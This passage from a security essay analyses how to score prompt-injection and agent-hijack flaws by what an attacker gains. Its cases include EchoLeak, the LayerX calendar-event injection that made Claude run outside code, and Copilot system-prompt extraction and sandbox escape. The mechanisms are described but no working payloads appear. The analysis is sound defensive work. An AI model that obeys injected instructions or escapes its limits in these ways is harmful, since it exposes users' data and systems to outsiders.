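Version 3.1 of CVSS handles this through scope, a yes-or-no entry for whether the harm crosses from one security authority to another. Reading every order scores 6.5 if scope is unchanged and 7.7 if it changes. For agents, scope often stays unchanged, because FIRST sees no change when an application already gives its users a restricted path to a shared resource and an attacker abuses that path. The shop's agent is such a path, since customers use it to see their own orders. An analyst following the guidance could therefore treat harm in the database as if it had happened inside the agent.

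In version 4.0, FIRST replaced scope with two separate sets of impacts, one for the vulnerable system and one for "subsequent systems", meaning anything outside it that suffers. Analysts draw the boundary by function and security policy. A database that serves only a smart speaker is part of the speaker. By the same reasoning, the order database is part of the agent's system if only the agent uses it, and a subsequent system if the warehouse uses it too. For a shop with a shared database, the outsider's delta looks like this:

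| System | Outsider's access before | Outsider's access after | Impact to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own server | Chat | Chat | None, if the hijack affects only the outsider's own chat |
| Order database | Own orders | All orders | Subsequent confidentiality: high |
| Payment company | May ask for a refund | Can trigger refunds up to $200 | Subsequent integrity: low |

An analyst who looked only at the hijacked component would find no harm. The shop can also use the split to see where it could limit the damage, for instance by having the payment company hold refunds for a day.

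FIRST says that an account people can create for themselves generally doesn't count as a required privilege. Anybody can register as a customer of the shop, so its outsider probably has no privileges before the attack, rather than low ones. In the 3.1 formula, that change alone would raise the score for reading every order from 6.5 to 7.5. An account that only a shop employee can get would still count as a required privilege.

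The privileges gained through one flaw can also differ between two companies that run the same product. Under FIRST's guidance, suppliers publish a base score for a reasonable worst case, and customers adjust it to their own circumstances. In one of FIRST's examples, a service normally runs with administrator rights, but a customer who runs it with fewer rights can lower all three impact ratings from high to low. A shop whose agent can read orders but not issue refunds could make a similar adjustment.

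Language models are an extreme case, since a model on its own has no permissions for an attacker to gain. Version 3.1's guidance for software libraries (code that other programs build in) is a useful precedent. FIRST has analysts score a library for its reasonable worst-case use and then score each product that contains it, with a 0 for any product that never calls the faulty part. A model's weakness to prompt injection could be scored the same way, with a high score in an agent that can open every order and a score near 0 in a chatbot that only recites opening hours.

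### Three questions for a vulnerability report

To apply the delta rule, analysts need to know what access an attack requires, but people who report flaws sometimes present that access as something the attacker gains. Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows at Microsoft for more than 30 years, collects such reports on his blog under a line from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* about being on the other side of an airtight hatchway. His 2017 post *Application crash reported as security vulnerability* lists the questions his team usually asks: who is the attacker, who is the victim, and what privileges has the attacker gained?

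The 2017 report, whose "Security implications" chapter was blank, described a series of menu choices and clicks that made an application crash. An attacker couldn't trigger the crash remotely and would have had to talk the victim through every step. Anyone with that much influence could simply tell the victim to download and run a malicious program. Chen also considered an attack that the report hadn't mentioned, in which malware already on the machine manipulates a copy of the application that has higher privileges, but Windows blocks this.

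Many of Chen's other cases involve an attacker who is already an administrator. In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, Chen (2013) discusses a report that a file with a certain name in a certain folder will force the machine to restart. Only administrators can write to that folder, and they can already shut the machine down. Chen compares the report to a complaint that someone in a power plant's control room could trip the circuit breaker by throwing all the auxiliary switches, when the same person could press the emergency shutdown button. He still thanks the finder and says Microsoft will fix the problem, because it is a real bug even though it gives an attacker nothing new.

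In the latest case, from July 2026, a researcher had reported that an attacker could switch off two security features by changing certain Windows settings. Chen (2026) points out that only administrators can change those settings, which exist to let them set security policy. He likens the report to calling a lock insecure because the door opens from the inside. After writing the post, he realized he had covered the same kind of report before, because Microsoft gets so many of them.

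Chen's answers use two different comparisons. In the administrator cases, the attacker has the same privileges before and after the attack, so the privilege delta is zero. In the crash case, the attacker has no special permissions, and Chen compares the attack with the attacker's best alternative, dismissing the report because a simpler trick would work at least as well. A threat modeller should make both comparisons, because either one can show that an attack adds nothing to what the attacker could already do.

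Finders sometimes reply that they left out an earlier step. In a Microsoft post from January 2024, the finder's demonstration began with total control over the program under attack. The finder explained that this control stood in for another flaw, which a real attacker would have to find first. Chen replied that the attack still assumed the attacker already had control. FIRST's rule for chains leads to the same conclusion. If the finder had a real first flaw, an analyst could score the two together, but a hypothetical flaw adds nothing to score.

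A report that skips the third question can also blame the wrong part of a system. A Microsoft post from 2010 concerns a script component that could overwrite files on a web server. The attacker had to run their own script on the server, and someone who can do that has little need of the component. Microsoft's *Reporting on what you could do* describes the same error in a case where the attacker is an administrator. Running the attack through a compromised program then adds only "style points", and the report blames an irrelevant component for something it couldn't control.

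An AI agent can easily be that irrelevant component. Suppose somebody reports that anyone who can edit the shop agent's standing instructions can make it give away money. The attacker is an employee whom the shop already trusts to set refund policy, so they gain nothing. Now suppose a stranger's email makes the agent send out other customers' orders. The attacker is the stranger, the victims are the customers, and the gain is access to orders the stranger had no right to see. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, passes the test for the same reason.

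The test assumes that the right people were given access in the first place. If a careless setting lets every temporary worker edit the agent's instructions, the first report is still wrong about the agent, but the setting is a real problem. Chen makes this point in a footnote about science-fiction films in which the heroes sneak in and switch off the enemy's shields. He blames whatever was supposed to protect the switch and sees no flaw in the shields. With agents, there is also a dispute over whether the comparison should start from the attacker's, the user's or the agent's own permissions, which rarely comes up with administrators' settings.

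### Baselines in Microsoft's severity table for AI

Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for flaws in AI systems. It has no formula, but several of its ratings depend on what an attacker would be able to do anyway:

| Flaw | Microsoft's rating | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection that takes another user's data or performs privileged actions on their behalf | Critical if it needs no action by a user, important if it needs a click or more | Attackers may use only their own data and privileges |
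| Prompt injection that only influences the model's output | Content issue, outside the severity scale | The attacker gains no access |
| Poisoning of a model that makes decisions affecting other users or shows them content | Critical | Attackers have no say over what other users get |
| Poisoning of a model that affects only the attacker | Low | People may mislead themselves |
| Theft of a confidential model | Critical | Outsiders don't have the model |
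| Theft of a public model | Low | Anyone can get the model |
| Reconstruction of training records | Important if confidential, moderate if general, low if public | Public records are available elsewhere |
| Extraction of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | Not in scope | The prompt is not a protected secret |

The ratings are Microsoft's, but the last column is an interpretation, which Microsoft's wording supports in places. Its example of reconstructing training data is a record that an attacker could not have produced "without access to the model". Anthropic treats system prompts in the same way and says this is because it publishes its own.

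The two ratings for model theft show the subtraction most plainly. Two attackers may use the same method and make equally good copies, but the one who copies a private model obtains a company secret, while the one who copies a public model gets a file they could have downloaded. The poisoning ratings work similarly, except that the baseline concerns who suffers rather than what the attacker already has. Strictly, stealing a public model should earn zero, but the lowest rating on Microsoft's scale is "low".

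Other distinctions in the table don't depend on the attacker's baseline access. Once the victim clicks a link, an attacker who needed that click gains exactly as much as one who didn't. The difference between critical and important therefore reflects how likely the attack is to work, much as the user interaction metric does in CVSS.

Applied to the shop, the table rates the outsider's hijack as critical because the outsider reads other people's orders without anyone's help. Read literally, it would rate the clerk's hijack as critical too, since those orders also belong to other people. Microsoft's baseline is a typical user with no rights beyond their own data. That suits a supplier with millions of customers it knows little about, but a shop that knows which employee carried out the attack can set a better baseline by looking up that employee's permissions.

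### Agent traits and attacker gains in the OWASP score

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, has gone further and built a numerical score for AI agents on top of CVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft in March 2026. AIVSS is short for the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System. An assessor starts with the flaw's score in CVSS 4.0 and then calculates:

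agentic uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + agentic uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum comes from ten traits of the agent, each of which scores 0, 0.5 or 1:

- how freely it acts without human approval
- how much its tools can do
- how far ordinary language controls it
- how much it draws on its surroundings
- how variable its behavior is
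- how hard its decisions are to trace
- how long it remembers
- whether it can take on other identities
- whether it works with other agents
- whether it can modify itself

The threat multiplier is 1 for flaws under active attack, 0.97 for flaws with a working demonstration and 0.5 for theoretical ones. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or absent defenses to 0.67 for strong ones.

OWASP justifies the extra term by arguing that an agent can do more with a flaw than a passive program can. In its example, a flaw that exposes a database and scores 8.0 is dangerous in a reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the data and email them to a competitor. This is a fair point about harm, but it doesn't show that the ten factors measure what a hijacker gains.

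Two of the OWASP factors, the reach of the agent's tools and its ability to assume other identities, partly capture what an attacker gains, because they describe permissions that a hijacker would take over. But OWASP also tells assessors to include every system the agent can reach when they work out the CVSS score, so the same permissions count twice. The remaining factors mostly describe how the agent works. Some may well affect the harm, since a hijack of an agent that nobody can audit is likely to last longer. Variable behavior could increase or reduce the harm, because an unpredictable agent is also harder for an attacker to steer. None of the factors depends on who the attacker is or what they could do before the attack.

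The effect is easier to see if the formula is rearranged. Let *k* be the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. Without mitigation:

AIVSS score = (1 − *k*) × CVSS score + *k* × 10

The result is a weighted average of the flaw's CVSS score and the maximum score of 10. A more agent-like system gives more weight to the 10 and less to the CVSS score. Any subtraction for the attacker's prior access would appear in the CVSS score, so it would also carry less weight.

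In one of OWASP's worked examples, a disgruntled employee with high privileges poisons the database that a company's public-relations agent uses, and the agent then leaks internal data. The CVSS score is 5.8 and the agent's factors add up to 7.5, so *k* is about 0.73 and the final score is 8.9. In another example, someone with a standard account benefits from an agent that has kept administrator credentials from an earlier session. This attacker gains a great deal, and the score rises from 8.7 to 9.7. The adjustment narrows the gap between the two flaws from 2.9 points to 0.8.

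Chen's third question raises a problem for the first example. OWASP says the employee's privileges include access to the poisoned database. If the employee could already change the database, corrupting its data is no gain, though OWASP scores the integrity impact as high. That leaves the leak, which an employee with high privileges could perhaps have carried out without the agent. The gain may be small, although the final score is a tenth of a point below critical.

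A flaw that gives the attacker nothing has a CVSS score of 0. With the public-relations agent's factors, the formula would raise that to 7.3, in the high band. An assessor would presumably not score such a flaw, but the formula also raises the scores of flaws that give the attacker only a little. OWASP itself mentions a flaw that goes from 2.1 to 7.1. It says such a result means that the agent's deployment is the main source of risk, and that the owner should restrict the agent's tools and autonomy before worrying about the flaw.

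That advice is reasonable, and it suggests a better use for the ten factors. They describe how dangerous a serious flaw would be in a given agent, which helps its owner decide how much freedom to give it. They give little indication of how much a particular hijack added to the attacker's access, so OWASP's "agentic uplift" differs from counterfactual uplift. Anyone scoring a hijack would do better to report the CVSS score and the factors separately. OWASP also cautions against averaging AIVSS scores or giving much weight to their decimal places, and calls the mitigation floor of 0.67 provisional.

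### Scores for attacks that change no permissions

CVSS suits a hijacked agent that hands over somebody's data, because it scores the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. It suits a chatbot jailbreak much less well, since a jailbreak usually changes no permissions. A strict analyst might rate all three impacts as "None" and get a score of 0, however dangerous the chatbot's answer.

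Looser scoring has the opposite problem. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) rates attacks on language models by conventional factors such as the attacker's skill, ease of exploitation and loss of confidentiality. Eight of the attacks are white-box jailbreaks, in which the attacker can inspect the model's internals. All eight score 6 or 7 for loss of integrity and 6 to 8 for ease of exploitation, all of which count as high. Ratings this close together do little to distinguish a serious jailbreak from a trivial one, though eight attacks of one type are a small sample. These jailbreaks may also add little to the access the attacker already has, because a white-box attacker who holds a copy of the model may be able to retrain it to drop its refusals.

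Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks when it made its model Claude Fable 5 available again in 2026. The scale adds four scores to give a level from 0 to 4. Two scores measure how much capability the jailbreak adds to the tools and information attackers already have, and how many different tasks it covers. The other two measure how easily people can find the jailbreak and how easily they can turn it into a working attack. A jailbreak gets a lower score for capability gain if only an expert could tell its good output from its bad, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

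If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, whatever its other qualities. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have given attackers a capability no other tool offered. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The OWASP formula has no comparable rule for ending scoring early.

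When the capability gain scores above zero, Anthropic adds the scores instead of multiplying them, as one would to calculate expected damage, so a jailbreak with a slight capability gain still gets the full score for being public. Reviewers can also raise the final level above the calculated one but never lower it, which makes overrating a jailbreak more likely than underrating it. Erring upward may be right for a company deciding how urgently to respond, but it biases an estimate of marginal harm.

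Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools seems to be spreading. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating in November 2026 that covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A capability gain depends on what other tools can do on the day of the assessment, so the shop can't look it up in its own records as it can a permission.

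## Whose access is the baseline when an AI acts for someone else

An investigator has to decide whose permissions to use as the baseline before looking them up. Suppose the shop gives its office staff an email assistant that can open whatever the employee using it can open. A stranger emails an employee, and the next time the employee asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant sends the stranger a list of customers. The access log shows that the assistant opened only what the employee was allowed to open. The attack gained nothing beyond the employee's permissions, but it gave the stranger a customer list that the stranger had no permission to open.

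The privilege delta subtracts the access the attacker already had, so the baseline is the stranger's permissions. It is easy to subtract the employee's by mistake, because the stranger never logs in and only the employee's name appears in the log.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

A program in the assistant's position is a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named the problem, using a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

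Tymshare's customers shared a compiler that could write debugging notes to a file the customer named. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the notes. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

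The compiler's permissions never changed, yet the customer destroyed a billing file that they had no right to touch. An analyst who took the compiler's permissions as the baseline would have recorded a gain of zero.

Hardy found a problem with each obvious repair. Barring the compiler from writing a customer's notes in its own directory would block people who had good reason to put them there. Barring it from the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files unprotected, and somebody would have to extend the list whenever a new one appeared. The underlying trouble was that the compiler drew authority from both its own license and the customer who ran it, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references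 that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the notes file, and nobody could give it one for the billing file without already having one.

The same problem is worse for AI agents. Surapani and colleagues point out that the agent choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different parties. Hardy's compiler at least received the file name separately from everything else, whereas a language model reads its user's request and a stranger's email as one stretch of text. Capabilities alone would not protect the customer list, because the assistant needs a capability for the list to do its job, and the stranger only has to influence when the assistant uses that capability.

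The shop's customer-service agent is the closer match to Hardy's compiler, because it has wide permissions of its own and the attacker is the person using it. If the shop let the agent open only the current customer's orders, the attacker would have little to gain by hijacking it. The same restriction would change nothing for the email assistant, which already has only its user's permissions and whose attacker is somebody else.

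### One sentence by three authors

The test by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, under which an action escalates privilege if anyone who influenced it lacked permission for it, works for both arrangements because it doesn't depend on who is logged in. In symbols, where *I*(*a*) is the set of principals who influenced action *a*, and *P*(*u*, *a*) means that principal *u* has permission for *a* at the moment it happens:

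*a* escalates privilege if and only if some *u* in *I*(*a*) lacks *P*(*u*, *a*)

The agent may therefore take only actions that every principal influencing it could take. Adding a principal can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

Suppose an employee on the shop's refunds team asks the agent to handle the day's messages, and the agent runs with that employee's permissions. The agent reads the sentence "Please refund order 1041." The employee can open orders and pay refunds, a colleague in the warehouse can only open orders, and a stranger can do neither.

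| Who wrote the sentence | Who influenced the agent | Opening the order | Paying the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | The employee | No escalation | No escalation |
| The warehouse colleague | The employee and the colleague | No escalation | Escalation |
| The stranger | The employee and the stranger | Escalation | Escalation |

The wording, the agent and the logged-in user are the same in every row. The verdict can also change from one day to the next. If the shop moves the colleague to the refunds team on Monday, the same note causes no escalation on Tuesday.

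Buckley and Schroeder de Witt use a similar comparison to prove that no fixed rule based only on the text and the user's request can protect an agent. They compare two runs in which the model sees exactly the same words, written in one run by someone with permission and in the other by an attacker. The rule has to give the same answer both times, so it either blocks a legitimate action or allows an illegitimate one. An investigator who has only the chat transcript can't tell the two runs apart either, and has to find out who wrote what.

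The colleague's row shows that the test is stricter than a measure of gain. Warehouse staff can always ask the refunds team for a refund, and the shop presumably wants them to when a parcel comes back broken. With the agent, the colleague could get one without a person's approval. If the refunds team would have approved nine out of ten such requests, the agent added at most one refund in ten. The test gives only a yes or a no, so whoever scores the hijack still has to subtract the refunds the colleague could have got by asking.

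The test does not directly cover data theft. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's guarantee concerns actions with outside effects. They leave messages and other disclosures to separate rules and say their theorem is not a result about data theft. The natural way to extend the test is to treat sending a file to an address as the action and ask whether everyone who influenced that action had the right to read the file.

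All of this assumes an accurate record of who influenced the agent, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call their most contestable assumption. It fails if a trusted employee copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only the employee as author. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*, describes a similar case, in which a researcher showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Copilot alter a report and copy the same instructions into the finished file. If the shop's records named only the employee who asked for that file, the stranger's sentence would move from the bottom row of the table to the top.

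It also fails when an attacker decides which messages arrive. Someone who controlled the shop's mail gateway could deliver a manager's order to pay a refund and hold back the later message canceling it. Only the manager, who was entitled to order the refund, would appear in the records. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's system blocks any action that draws on text of unknown authorship. An investigator working afterward can't block the action and has to estimate who was behind it.

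### What the sender of an email gained from EchoLeak

The attacker clearly wrote the malicious email in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. At the start, the attacker could email an employee of a company that used Copilot, but had no access inside the company and couldn't question Copilot, which answered only the company's own users (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). Copilot could read the employee's email and every file the employee could open. When the employee later asked an ordinary work question, Copilot could pick up the attacker's email along with other material and send some of that material out, without the employee clicking on anything.

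| Material | Sender's access before | Sender's access after |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's own email | Yes | Yes |
| The employee's other email | None | Whatever Copilot retrieved to answer the employee |
| Files the employee could open | None | Whatever Copilot retrieved to answer the employee |
| Files closed to the employee | None | None |

The sender could not browse at will and had to wait for the employee to ask Copilot a suitable question. But the sender, who started with no access to the employee's data, could potentially obtain anything the employee could read. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' complaint that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Copilot itself opened only what the employee had permission to read.

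According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 under CVSS 3.1, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Microsoft's vector, reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), includes a low integrity impact and harm that crosses from one security authority to another. The database's vector, in Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes neither. The crossing accounts for more of the gap, since adding it alone would raise the database's score to 8.6.

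Both scorers used the attacker's access as the baseline. They recorded that the attack needed no privileges and rated the loss of confidentiality high, and Microsoft's description refers to "an unauthorized attacker". If an analyst had started from the employee's permissions instead, the delta rule in CVSS would have required a confidentiality impact of none, and the database's score would have dropped from 7.5 to 0.

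EchoLeak seems to have done no harm. Researchers at Aim Security reported it privately in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it before the announcement on June 11. The table and the scores therefore describe what an attacker could have gained. The uplift would have been smaller than the table suggests, because someone who can email an employee can also try to trick the employee directly. That sometimes works, but it depends on the employee making a mistake.

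A related flaw, Shadowleak, affected OpenAI's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the stolen data left from the service's side, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might not record it. An investigator who checked only those places would find the user's assistant reading that user's mail, as it was supposed to. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. Copilot has since had more problems of this kind, including SearchLeak, which the Cloud Security Alliance says Microsoft rated critical, and ReLeak, a set of three methods that Fadilpašić (2026) reported on December 5, 2026, in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*.

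### The argument that prompt injection is not a vulnerability

Some security researchers think that reports of this kind blame the wrong thing. Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, holds that injection is very often a "delivery mechanism", and that about 95% of the time the real flaw is what the application lets the model do. Another security blogger, chasepd, argues that most injection flaws with any impact are traditional vulnerabilities in disguise. Put together, and with one unstated premise (the second) filled in, the argument runs:

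1. Nobody can guarantee that a language model will ignore every instruction planted in the text it reads.
2. A vulnerability is something an owner can fix.
3. A model by itself only produces text. Money moves or data leaves only because an application acts on that text.
4. Owners can restrict what the application does, whatever text the model produces.
5. The vulnerability is therefore the missing restriction, and the injection is just how the attacker got to it.

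Thacker supports this with an assistant that reads its user's email. An injected message could make it leak data by loading an outside image, sending an email or fetching a web page. The injection is much the same each time, but each leak needs a different fix. The owner can load images only from trusted sites, make the user approve outgoing mail, or limit which pages the assistant may fetch. Thacker also complains that companies paying for vulnerability reports sometimes reject reports of these leaks as duplicates because they all mention "prompt injection", which costs the finders money and leaves flaws unfixed.

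The argument is most convincing when chasepd removes the model. In one example, a car dealer's agent agrees to sell a car for $1, and the ordering system accepts the price. A buyer who sent that order straight to the ordering system would also have got the car for $1, so the AI wasn't needed and the loss belongs in the baseline. In another example, an agent hands one user's data to another. If the owner gives the agent only the permissions of whoever is using it, either the leak stops or the user could have fetched the data without the agent. That reasoning is right for the shop's customer-service agent.

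It fails for EchoLeak because it assumes that the person giving the instruction is the person whose permissions the agent has. Copilot already had only the employee's permissions, but the leak was still possible, and the sender could not have fetched the files without Copilot. Microsoft (2025) uses the same distinction to separate direct from indirect injection, and most of chasepd's examples are direct. He accepts that injection matters when a capable AI works out of its user's sight, such as when a coding assistant opens a stranger's project while it has access to the user's private code. He adds that the user would usually have had to switch off the approval prompts or click through them.

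Looking for a single root cause may also be a mistake. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, attributes such leaks to a "lethal trifecta" of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. The leak can't happen if any one of them is missing, so all three are causes under a but-for test. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* notes that Copilot has the private data and the untrusted text by default, because it reads a company's documents and incoming mail, and that many vendors have had to patch the route by which data leaves. That supports Thacker's advice on repairs. But vendors may patch that route mainly because an assistant that couldn't read mail would be of little use, and this practical reason doesn't make the private data or the malicious text any less of a cause.

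Thacker makes an exception to the fourth premise for the remaining 5% or so of cases. For example, an attacker can leave text in security logs that persuades the AI reviewing them to ignore a real attack. Restricting the AI's tools would not help, and having a person recheck every alert would make the AI pointless. The shop's agent has a similar problem whenever it decides by itself whether a complaint is honest.

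Surapani and colleagues agree with Thacker that the check should happen where the agent calls a tool. They treat prompt injection as a way around authorization and a variant of the confused deputy, in which an attacker uses outside text to act with the user's authority. Unlike Thacker, they count this use of the user's authority as the security failure itself. Their view seems to describe EchoLeak better, since Copilot was supposed to have the permissions it used.

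The label matters less for scoring than for repairs. The baseline removes only the attacker's control, so all the data EchoLeak could leak counts as harm from the hijack, wherever Microsoft made the repair. Reward programs for vulnerability reports make a similar compromise. GitHub won't pay for a report showing only that outside text can influence its own Copilot, a coding assistant, but it may pay for one that demonstrates a concrete effect, such as privilege escalation or exposure of another customer's data.

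### LayerX and Anthropic on a calendar event

On February 9, 2026, the security firm LayerX reported a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's Claude to other services and to programs on the user's computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a user who has one extension that reads Google Calendar and another that can run commands. The user asks Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". One event contains instructions from an outsider, and Claude follows them and runs the outsider's code on the user's computer without asking for confirmation. LayerX scored the flaw 10 out of 10.

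Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, calling it "outside our current threat model" because the extensions are local development tools that run in the user's own environment with permissions the user has granted. A spokesperson added that the victim would need to have deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts, and compared this to installing any third-party software.

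In its replies, Anthropic doesn't dispute that the demonstration worked. LayerX says the extensions run with full privileges on the computer, while Anthropic says their access depends on the user's permissions. But the main disagreement is about whose access to start from. LayerX started from someone who could get an event onto the user's calendar, and who went from writing text there to running programs on the computer. Anthropic started from the user, who had already allowed Claude to run programs, so the user's permissions didn't change.

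LayerX has the right baseline for measuring what an attacker gains. The user agreed to let Claude run commands, but nothing in either account suggests that the user agreed to let people who write calendar events do so. In Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's treatment of delegation, one principal can pass authority to another only by an explicit, recorded grant that is limited to particular actions. A meeting invitation isn't such a grant. Under their test, the action escalated privilege because the event's author influenced it without having permission to take it.

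Anthropic's conditions still reduce the number of likely victims, though they don't make the attack less severe for the rest. Users who keep the prompts switched on, or who never install an extension that can run commands, are much less exposed, so LayerX's figure of more than 10,000 active users probably overstates how many people an outsider could attack this way.

The score of 10 is at the upper end of what is reasonable. LayerX assumed that the attack needs no user interaction, although the user has to ask Claude to deal with the calendar. EchoLeak's score rests on the same assumption about employees' questions to Copilot. An analyst who counted the request as interaction would get 9.6 under the version 3 formula, and one who also put Claude and the computer under a single security authority would get 8.8. Starting from the user's permissions, as Anthropic did, would bring the score to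 0, so the choice of baseline matters far more than any other judgment in the score.

Anthropic had treated an earlier set of reports differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* reports that the firm Koi Security found flaws rated 8.9 in Anthropic's own extensions for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. Anthropic patched all three, according to *Critical Flaw Discovered in Claude Desktop Extensions, Patched by Anthropic* (Verma, 2025). The flaws let an attacker run commands on the user's computer, so the attacker gained about as much as in LayerX's demonstration. But a user who installs a notes extension has not agreed to let it run arbitrary commands, whereas the extension in LayerX's demonstration is designed to run them. Anthropic's decisions are consistent if the test is whether a tool exceeded what its user had granted, but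 harder to reconcile if the test is what an outsider gained.

Other vendors have reasoned the same way. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that the vendor did not consider the flaw a security issue, because users are supposed to mark a project as trusted before working in it. Both vendors treat one decision by the user as covering any content from outsiders that the AI later reads.

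According to LayerX, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*, Anthropic also refused to fix the flaw because a fix would stop Claude from combining tools freely and so make it less useful. That may be a sound commercial reason, but it doesn't affect how much an attacker gains. LayerX's report still describes the flaw as apparently unfixed. Infosecurity Magazine updated its article a day after LayerX published, but only to add Anthropic's comments.

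### Russell and Microsoft on four Copilot behaviors

In the second dispute, the person who reported the problems, rather than the vendor, chose the less suitable baseline. John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, reported four problems in Copilot around the start of 2026. TecnetOne, a security company, lists them as direct and indirect prompt injection that exposed the system prompt, a way to upload file types that Copilot normally refuses, and a way to run commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses for its own work. HackingPassion, a security blog, quotes Microsoft as saying that the cases "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

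According to TecnetOne's summary, Microsoft reasoned that the behaviors crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and involved no unauthorized access to data or gain in privileges. Microsoft's baseline was what the user could already access, while Russell's was what Copilot's designers intended users to be able to do, so Russell counted anything past an intended limit as a flaw. Microsoft's objections concern the impact of the behaviors, not whether they occurred.

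Russell also pointed out that Anthropic's Claude rejects the same inputs. This is good evidence against the claim that such behavior is an unavoidable limitation of language models, and it suggests that Microsoft could have blocked these inputs. But a flaw can be avoidable without giving anyone new access, as when customers get the shop's agent to write rude poems.

The reports in the two disputes differ in who writes the decisive text and who bears the effects:

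| Report | Who supplies the text | What changes | Does an outsider gain access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerX: calendar event | An outsider | The outsider can run programs on the user's computer | Yes |
| Russell: system prompt by direct injection | The user | The user sees Copilot's standing instructions | No |
| Russell: system prompt by indirect injection | Possibly an outsider | The user's session exposes the instructions | Only if they leave the session |
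| Russell: refused file types | The user | The user can have Copilot analyze their own file | No |
| Russell: commands in the isolated environment | The user | The user can run commands where Copilot runs its own | Only if the commands get out of that environment |

The indirect injection deserved the closest look because a document's author can be someone other than the user. But it exposed the system prompt, which isn't a secret under Microsoft's severity table for AI. According to TecnetOne, OWASP similarly says that seeing a system prompt does no harm by itself, but it can if the prompt contains sensitive data or the owner relies on it to enforce security rules. If the same injection had exposed the user's files to the document's author, it would have been a vulnerability like EchoLeak.

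The answer about commands depends on whether the sandbox is actually isolated. *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026) reports that researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs used a single Word document to escape Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Russell had not reported an escape, so this later work doesn't turn his finding into a vulnerability, but it does mean that anyone assessing a report like his should also ask what an attacker could reach by escaping the sandbox.

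Anthropic's "own environment" defense differs from Microsoft's "own session" defense, though the two sound alike. In at least three of Russell's four cases, the person who typed the text was also the only person it affected. In LayerX's case, the tool runs in the user's own environment, but someone outside it wrote the instructions.

Microsoft handled an outsider's attack on the same product differently. According to HackingPassion, about a week after Russell's disclosure Microsoft patched Reprompt, a flaw that let an attacker take a user's name, location, recent files and conversation history after the user clicked one link. Microsoft has not since changed its reward rules in Russell's favor. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* still excludes attempts to leak the system prompt and injections that have no security impact "on users other than the attacker". The program's revision history lists only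 one change in 2026, to the instructions for getting started.

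## What a hijack can add without granting new permissions

An unchanged permission table fairly summarized most of Russell's reports, but in other cases it can badly understate the harm. Suppose an outsider gets the shop's agent to recommend one brand of kettle to every customer who asks. The outsider still can't read a stranger's order or issue a refund, so the privilege delta is zero, but some customers end up with a worse kettle than they would have chosen.

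At least six gains of this kind are common enough to define. Each has its own test, which applies the uplift comparison to that gain alone.

| Gain | What the attacker gets | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed trust | People act on a message because it seems to come from their assistant | How many more people follow the message than would follow it as a labeled advertisement or a stranger's email? |
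| Someone else's identity and bill | The provider's records and invoices name the victim | What would the same use have cost on the attacker's own account, and could the attacker have opened one? |
| Freedom from bans | Misuse continues after the provider would normally have closed the account | How much longer does it last than on accounts the attacker could open, including new ones after each ban? |
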